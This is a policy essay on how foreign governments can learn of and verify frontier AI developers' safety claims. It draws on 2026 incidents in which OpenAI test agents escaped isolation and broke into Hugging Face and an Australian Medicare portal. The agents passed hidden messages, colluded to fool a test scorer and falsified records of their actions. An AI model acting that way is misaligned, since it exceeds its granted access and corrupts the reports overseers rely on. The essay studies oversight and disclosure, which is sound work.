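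The audit dispute supports this view too. Chinese authorities had obstructed American inspectors for years, yet within weeks of the August 2022 agreement they provided every document and witness the inspectors requested. The control that had made their assurances hard to believe also let them keep a promise quickly and completely once the leadership decided to.

A regulator's independence can be an obstacle in a negotiation. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that each would send the other quarterly summaries of its developers' internal models. Beijing could order its companies to comply. The US government couldn't order California's Office of Emergency Services to hand over the summaries it holds under SB 53, and a court might block a federal demand to the companies if no legislation authorized it. Chinese negotiators could fairly object that an American president might not be able to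 deliver what he promised.

But a promise that depends on the executive alone is also easy to withdraw. The PCAOB kept the right to reverse its finding at any time because Chinese authorities might start obstructing it again. If Congress passed a law requiring the quarterly summaries, a later president couldn't lawfully end them without going back to Congress, and companies or legislators might sue if he tried.

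The value of central control to a foreign government therefore depends on what that government wants to know. The Chinese leadership can make sure that a report arrives on time and covers every company on an agreed list. But its control gives a reader much less reason to believe a report that contains no bad news when bad news would be embarrassing. The American inspectors in Hong Kong dealt with this by relying on Chinese officials only to get them into the room and produce the papers. The inspectors themselves chose which audits to read.

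## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 revealed, and through which channel

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. Foreign governments had no inspectors like those in Hong Kong, so they had to wait for someone to tell them. They could read about one break-in the day after OpenAI worked out what had happened, but Australia heard about the other, which affected its own systems, almost three months late.

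### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
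|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another on an internal server and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using the server as a message board; they advise that the test needn't stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI finds the server compromised, repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff |
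| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 19 and 20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |

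In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be literally true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the attack ended. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had received an alert, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The accounts also differ on who contacted whom. The California Attorney General wrote in his November lawsuit that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but the technical report describes OpenAI contacting Hugging Face. An official in London can't determine from public documents which accounts are correct.

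OpenAI released the details in stages, while others pressed it for more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) appeared three days after the first statement. On July 28, OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that update with the victim's much fuller account. On August 5, OpenAI's executives spoke publicly about the attack for the first time. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents' messages went back well before July. OpenAI's July 21 statement had mentioned none of the earlier episodes.

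OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and says the company's leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the message board in early July. The technical report concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. This complicates any law whose deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27, but the people who would have had to recognise a reportable incident apparently did not.

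### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, 44 days after the attack ended.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement had described models trying to steal test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Some agents also worked out how to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

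The corrected motive is more worrying for a foreign government than the original one. If agents steal answers, one test result is worthless, but if hundreds of agents cooperate to deceive a scorer and alter their own records, the government also has to question the other test results in the developer's model reports.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the period it covered and excluded its own response, its repair plans and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described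 as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues also admitted knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The official might therefore trust the report's figures more than its tone. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested compulsory investigations if companies won't offer the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

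Still, OpenAI showed its guests over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, the second time because they complained that their data was incomplete. No disclosure law would have given the official as much detail about how these agents behaved.

### The reporting duties that applied in July

Nobody was hurt, and Pho reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The falsified records might have brought the attack under the Act's category for models that deceive their developers, which doesn't require harm. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer rather than their developer, or that the deception didn't show the increase in catastrophic risk that the Act requires. Even if the Act had required a report, it would have gone to a state office with no duty to tell the British government or the EU.

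Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. According to Gao, he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke a European rule. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the company had until July 25 to report, four days after the blog post. OpenAI might also have argued that the duty to report didn't apply, because an internal prototype had done most of the hacking. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

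Benifei sits in the Parliament, so he might not have known about a confidential report to the AI Office. His complaint is good evidence that European politicians relied on the blog post, but weaker evidence that nobody had told the AI Office. The AI Office couldn't have compelled a report in July, before its enforcement powers began.

OpenAI therefore made its public statement sooner than either set of rules would have required. SB 53 would have allowed 15 days, until August 4. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and with the FBI involved, OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long.

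### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian case is a better test of what OpenAI discloses when the victim hasn't noticed a breach. On June 19, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

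OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

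The Australian government made the breach public on September 24, Australian time. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

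OpenAI and Albanese agreed that there was no evidence the agent had accessed patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's finding that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, which OpenAI publicly described as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the agent had also written files to a server. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. But OpenAI's private email to Services Australia had already said that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back, so on this point the government learned more from OpenAI than the public did.

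No law clearly required OpenAI to send the notice. The breach injured nobody, so SB 53's main categories didn't apply, and Australia has no equivalent law. Australian privacy law can require an organisation to report a breach of personal information that it holds, but that rule would apply more naturally to Services Australia than to an intruder, and neither side found that any personal information had been exposed. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* considers how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI gains access without permission. Even if the agent broke a law against unauthorised access, that law wouldn't by itself require OpenAI to report the breach. The Australian government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

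A reporting duty would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach, but the email came on day 83, September 10. A five-day deadline running from August 12 would have brought the email forward to August 17, and a 15-day deadline to August 27. To warn Australia in June, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its own agents. Australia could have saved several days by giving developers a contact who was expecting urgent messages.

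OpenAI deserves some credit for looking, because Services Australia began to investigate only after it read the email and might never have found the breach itself. But OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face on August 26, at least two weeks after recording the Medicare breach and two weeks before telling Australia. A foreign official would have been wrong to take the detail in that report as a sign that OpenAI was equally open about other incidents.

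### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The cases were unflattering, and no disclosure law is known to have required OpenAI to publish them, so publishing them looks like a voluntary signal that a careless developer would avoid sending.

The timing makes OpenAI's disclosures less impressive. California had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and its Department of Justice served its subpoena at the end of September. Albanese had complained at the United Nations a week earlier. In mid-October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Many concerned other harms, but they gave the company more reason to show it was being open.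 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that month, which makes its openness harder to judge.

A disclosure made under pressure is weaker evidence that a developer is careful, because pressure leads careless developers to disclose too. Suppose that, without outside pressure, 20% of careful developers and 2% of careless ones would publish a list like OpenAI's. The list would then raise an official's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 91%. If an investigation led 80% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones to publish, the list would raise that belief to only 57%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's situation in October was much closer to the second case.

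Publication could also have been preparation for litigation. A company that publishes first chooses the wording and can later tell a court that it was transparent. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with publicly available information and "self-serving blog posts". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described the company's response to the Hugging Face attack as an "extensive and transparent effort". But defence lawyers usually tell clients under investigation to say less, and each published case gives a plaintiff something to quote.

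OpenAI probably published under pressure, but published more than the pressure required. The official should give most weight to any case that no victim, journalist or regulator was likely to uncover. As with Google's admission, she can be fairly confident that the incidents happened, but she shouldn't assume the list is complete. California says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total and the published one may measure different things, so she can't conclude that OpenAI published less than a quarter of its cases. She can ask the company to explain the difference.

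### California's lawsuit and the force of general law

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) notes that Bonta began investigating after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable".

The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta is seeking penalties, the surrender of profits, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

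If the suit succeeds, it will strengthen voluntary disclosures as evidence. The Unfair Competition Law isn't limited to the subjects covered by SB 53's ban on false statements, so it can apply to a blog post about how a company monitors its tests, even if nobody has died and no statute required the post. The threat of punishment would then apply to voluntary disclosures as well as required ones, and the official would have less reason to dismiss the voluntary ones.

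But the suit came four months after an attack that the whole industry had heard about. The Attorney General is much less likely to examine a false reassurance about a model that has caused no public trouble. Only the deception claim bears directly on whether a reader can believe a developer, because the nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created and could succeed even if everything the company said was true.

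General law lets more people sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies four days before Bonta sued. However, private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and it is unclear whether a foreign government that paid to clean up after an agent would qualify.

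The complaint is also a source of information, since it made public the figure of more than 80 incidents. But an adversary wrote it, and the official should read it with that in mind. It refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", which sounds worse than anything Australia has reported about the Medicare portal. It also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by supplying little beyond public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

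Boone reports that Bonta also used OpenAI's candour against it, citing its disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring and its research report finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Citing such material is fair in a lawsuit about safety, but another developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

### How the channels compare

The table measures speed from the incident itself, because a foreign government needs to protect its systems even if the developer has not noticed the incident.

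| Channel | Speed | Detail | Independence from the developer | Reach to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's public account | 3 days after the attack ended | Brief at first, then in depth, but limited to what the victim could see | High, though a victim has its own interests | Everyone |
| OpenAI's public statements | 8 days; the technical report took 44 | Thin at first, then extensive | None | Everyone |
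| METR's investigation | 44 days | Extensive on the agents' behaviour, within OpenAI's limits | Partial | Everyone |
| OpenAI's email to Australia | 83 days | Specific, with an offer of evidence | None | Australia alone |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Months, for most cases | Selected by OpenAI | None | Everyone |
| SB 53 incident report | Not required for Hugging Face, according to the state | None | The state would rely on the developer's account | No right of access |
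| EU incident report | Up to 5 days from awareness under the Code, if the duty applied | Unknown | The AI Office can ask its own questions | The AI Office; others only by arrangement |
| California's subpoena and lawsuit | 4 months | A total and some allegations; the evidence remains mostly private | High, but dependent on OpenAI's answers | Everyone can read the complaint |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the fastest source, but only because it could detect an intruder. Services Australia had no warning to publish. Even without a new disclosure law, a foreign government can therefore usefully improve its own monitoring and ask local companies to report suspicious activity by AI agents.

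The mandates did worst in these cases, largely because legislators had set the thresholds too high or hadn't passed a relevant law. Nobody outside government has seen a mandated report on either incident, so neither case shows whether a developer would have been more honest in one. The official can therefore learn more from the comparison about which channels carried information than about which to believe.

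### Incidents that nobody disclosed

Two break-ins and a list of cases are a small sample, and almost all of it concerns OpenAI, but other developers have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. In their complaint, the advocacy groups also cite reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to police in Philadelphia.

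OpenAI compiled its long list after searching billions of past runs. A developer that had never searched would have nothing to publish, so the length of the list doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are the worst behaved. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The lack of a comparable list from a Chinese developer could mean that its agents behave well, that it hasn't looked, or that it or its government prefers to say nothing.

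The official could roughly estimate how many incidents go undisclosed by comparing a developer's disclosures with an independent list of incidents. Suppose that outside security teams discovered ten break-ins by one developer's agents, and that the developer had already disclosed four of them. She might guess that it discloses about 40% of such incidents. The true share would probably be lower, because incidents that outsiders can detect are also the easiest for a developer to find and the hardest for it to hide. She would need to know when the developer first disclosed each case, to check that it did so before the outsiders came forward.

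## Independent checks that a foreign government could rely on

Outside security teams can discover a break-in, but not a bad test result that a developer has kept in its own files. To learn about such a result, the official in London needs someone who has access to the company and no stake in its success. If that person confirms a developer's claim, the official still has to trust the checker, but she no longer has to take the developer's word for it or hope that California would have punished a lie.

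The value of an independent check depends on what the evaluator could see. Suppose an evaluator confirms 90% of true safety claims and 30% of false ones. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would raise a foreign official's belief in a claim from 50% to 75%. If a second evaluator of the same quality, with its own access and tests, also confirmed the claim, the official's belief would rise to 90%. But if both evaluators saw only the files that the developer had picked for them, they would tend to miss the same false claims. In the worst case, the second would confirm whatever the first had confirmed, and the official's belief would stay at 75%.

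### Audits

Before passing SB 53, California's legislators removed a requirement for developers to retain a third-party evaluator. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law overall. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has since begun to regulate auditors through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out "covered" audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) adds that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors'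 independence and integrity.

These laws may not change much for frontier developers on their own. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and SB 53 doesn't require one. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary. An audit of controls also covers less than the official wants to know. The auditor might confirm that the right manager reviewed a pathogen test before release, without repeating the test or checking whether it was sound.

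OpenAI supported both measures, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A foreign government has reason to share this concern, even though trade associations often raise it about state laws. If every jurisdiction audits to its own standard, an official has to learn each standard before she can interpret a clean audit.

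### Trusting and verifying

California's "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a broader AI safety bill. The report took no position on particular legislation. Using cases from consumer products and energy, it argued that the state should first require companies to publish information and then have robust ways to verify their safety claims independently. It also recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators.

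A safe harbour legally protects researchers who test a product in good faith. Without one, a developer can threaten a researcher whose tests break its terms of service. A safe harbour that covered foreigners would let a British university try to defeat a released model's safeguards without asking permission, and no government would have to negotiate anything. The university still couldn't test models that a company uses only internally.

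In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Scott Singer and colleagues examined how to carry out this approach under SB 53. Decisions still open included how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment, and to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. So far California has done more to trust developers' disclosures than to verify them, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee foreign governments either that confidence or those reports.

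### Evaluators inside the companies

Bills introduced on December 7, 2026, would add much of the missing verification. The most relevant is AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The bill would also replace the revenue threshold for large developers with a spending threshold of over $100 million a year on frontier research and development, which would bring in well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

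An embedded evaluator could compare a published report with the records behind it and notice problems months before an annual auditor would hear about them. An evaluator who had read the June alert about the agents' message board might have disagreed with the OpenAI staff who advised that the test needn't stop. The evaluator might also have missed the alert's significance, as the staff did, but wouldn't have had a product schedule to meet.

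AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to the kind of loss of control that happened over the summer, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it, which might include ordering a developer to warn a foreign government. With this power in August, California could have chosen to let Australia know within days that OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach.

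The bill has a reasonable chance of passing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects it to pass in similar form, and notes that the Attorney General formally co-sponsors it and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. But legislators start work in earnest only on January 4, 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and they removed the provision for an outside evaluator from SB 53 late in the same process.

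A companion bill, SB 27, would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would be subject to independent verification, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. If the share a company used for research and development rose from 40% to 70% in three months, a foreign official would be warned that the company's internal models might soon be well ahead of the ones it sold. Computing power is also easier to measure than safety because its use leaves records of chips, electricity and payments.

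The categories would be harder to police. A developer that trained a model to watch other models for misbehaviour could count the work as risk reduction or as research. Because the reports would be public, the Chinese government would read them on the same day as the British government and might respond to a jump by speeding up work at its own laboratories. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another part of the December package, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Foreign governments could hardly rely on a moratorium unless someone such as an embedded evaluator confirmed that companies were obeying it.

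Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed some of the same measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait could be useful abroad because a foreign institute, if given access, could test the stronger model before it helped to build its successor.

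A proposal like this commits the person making it to fairly little. A careless company could endorse the same list, expecting that legislators would never pass it, so the official will learn more from the access a developer grants today. Anthropic's record on access is mixed. It opened its best internal models to METR for the May assessment, but it reportedly left out Britain's institute, perhaps because the federal framework gave it no choice. Those reports came only days before Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, first called for the industry to slow down.

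### A list of every change

The easiest check in this section is to compare a company's account of changes to its safety framework with the framework's text, which requires no special access. Zhu found that companies' own accounts failed to identify many of these changes. He proposed requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text.

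Existing rules require less precision. Under SB 53, a company must justify changes to its framework, and under the EU's Code of Practice it must keep a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company could meet either requirement with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", without identifying which requirements changed. In a proper entry, the company would state that it had reduced its promised outside testing from 20 days to five, and that this was a weakening.

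With such a list, the official could review the 44 material changes that Zhu counted in xAI's June 2026 revision in under four hours, at five minutes per change. She could also test whether the list was complete by using a free program to mark every difference between the two versions, then checking ten of the material changes at random against the list. If a developer had left 30% of its material changes off the list, she would have a 97% chance of finding at least one omission.

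This makes the duty unusually easy to enforce. Anyone can prove that a list is incomplete by comparing two public documents, whereas the Attorney General needs internal records, and perhaps a whistleblower, to prove that a developer lied about a pathogen test. A developer should therefore expect somebody to catch an omission, so even California's small fines might deter one. The EU's AI Office could start checking lists without a new law, because the companies that signed the Code already send it each updated framework. It could calculate the share of changes that each signatory failed to identify.

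The old versions have to remain available, though. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label, and two of those changes were material. The Midas Project runs a monitor that logs such edits, including unannounced ones, but a legal duty to keep every version online would be safer than relying on a charity's monitor.

Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty. That seems slightly too generous, since a redline marks a punctuation change as prominently as a deleted commitment and often doesn't show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. Companies and regulators would also argue over which changes were material. Most importantly, the list would confirm only what a developer had promised, and a company could publish a perfect account of its revisions and then ignore the framework. An outside auditor could check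 whether the company follows the framework, and the list would help with that, because an auditor who reads only the current text would mistake every unannounced weakening for the normal standard.

### Evaluators that more than one state accepts

An evaluator appointed by California may satisfy the British government but not the Chinese government. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust the results of a check if they took part in it.

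AI safety institutes have some experience with independent checks. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust anyone else's summary, and two institutes with separate access are less likely to make the same mistake. However, the developers agreed to those tests voluntarily and could decline the next one. Their home government could also forbid it.

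Institutes or regulators that can't get access themselves could still benefit from a rule allowing others to share findings with them. American audit law offers a model. In 2010 Congress allowed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to share confidential inspection findings with foreign audit regulators that gave assurances of confidentiality. California could add a similar clause to AB 1 for its embedded evaluators' findings. If the clause referred to "public authorities" instead of "regulators", Britain's AI Security Institute could qualify, though it may not under the EU's rule. The federal government might object that California was conducting its own foreign policy, and a court might agree. The clause would be easier to defend if it let the federal government block a particular transfer for a stated reason, and a refusal would at least show the foreign official that relevant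 findings existed.

Rival governments would probably need a joint team of evaluators. Suppose an American and a Chinese evaluator examined the same evidence and issued a statement only if both agreed. An analyst in Beijing who thought the American would approve anything could still rely on the Chinese evaluator. If the Chinese evaluator confirmed 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, an analyst who had given a claim a 50% chance of being true could raise that to at least 90% after a joint statement confirmed it.

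Either government seems unlikely to allow this for its most capable models. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two of them. The governments might allow a smaller task, such as examining the logs of one incident to confirm that it was an accident. The team could also come from third countries, with each side able to reject individual members. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gives states a similar right to reject its inspectors. In 2023 Iran used that right to exclude several of the most experienced ones, so an agreement on AI would need to limit how many people a government could reject.

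| Check | What it could confirm | Who still has to agree | What a foreign government would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | That a developer complied with the law and has working controls | Nobody, unless federal law intervenes | A redacted report, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Embedded evaluators under AB 1 | That published results match internal records | California's Legislature and Governor | Whatever the final law allows California to share |
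| Computing reports under SB 27 | How much computing power goes into building stronger models | California's Legislature and Governor | The full reports |
| List of framework changes | That a developer has admitted each weakened commitment | A legislature, or any developer willing to do it | The full list |
| Joint testing by institutes | What a model can do in tests that governments chose | The developer and its home state | Its own results, if it takes part |
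| Team from rival states | An agreed fact, such as the cause of an accident | Both governments and the developer | The joint statement |

### Leaks and capture

All of these checks except the list of changes bring outsiders closer to dangerous information. Someone who reads every test record learns which prompts defeat a model's safeguards and where its security is weak. Adding five evaluators to 500 employees who already have access raises the number of people who could leak this information by only 1%, but the evaluators report to a government, whose computers then become a target for thieves. Foreign evaluators pose an extra risk because their home state could order them to hand over what they saw.

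Evaluators could work only on the developer's machines and take away only a short statement, which the developer would first check for secrets. This would protect the secrets but also let the developer remove embarrassing findings. OpenAI had a broad power of this kind over the investigation by METR and a colleague from Redwood Research. The evaluators could be required to state how many passages the developer had removed and why, and a judge or another outsider could decide any disputes.

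Regulatory capture is a slower problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Critics make the same charge against the Californian bills, arguing that heavy rules protect the leading companies. Mowshowitz answers that the bills' meaningful restrictions would apply only to the frontier laboratories, putting them at a disadvantage. That seems right for evaluators and limits on computing power, which smaller competitors would mostly escape.

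Evaluators may still grow too close to the companies they watch. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described the bank's own supervisors as too deferential. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators, which would at least prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one. Rotating evaluators could also help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one power plant, though even two years at one company might be long for an AI evaluator.

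Independence is harder to secure because few people are qualified to do this work. The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 discloses that, by publication, one contributor had gone to Anthropic, an adviser had gone to OpenAI and another contributor had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The contributor now at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also been one of the three leaders of the 2025 California report. Nothing suggests that these moves affected what anyone wrote, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a laboratory has a reason to avoid offending it. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a period after they assess it would reduce the temptation, though it would also deter some good candidates.

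### The dispute over talking to METR

Evaluators depend on developers for documents, and also for employees who will tell them where to look in millions of pages of records.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's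 communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A company may have good reasons to control which secrets its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, but it is also possible that OpenAI was punishing people for being too frank. An official abroad can't tell which without seeing the messages and the policies. Future evaluations could be affected in much the same way in both cases, because an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may let a manager answer METR's questions. If this made an evaluator approve 60% of false claims instead of 30%, its approval would raise the official's belief in a claim to only 60%, instead of 75%. She should ask METR whether OpenAI's staff still speak to it freely and whether managers sit in on the conversations.

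The law currently gives little help to employees who talk to outside evaluators. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't mention reports to an evaluator such as METR. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections. To make its embedded evaluators useful, it should protect any employee or contractor who answers their questions, even without a manager's approval. The American audit inspectors in Hong Kong insisted on being able to question anyone involved before relying on what they had read.
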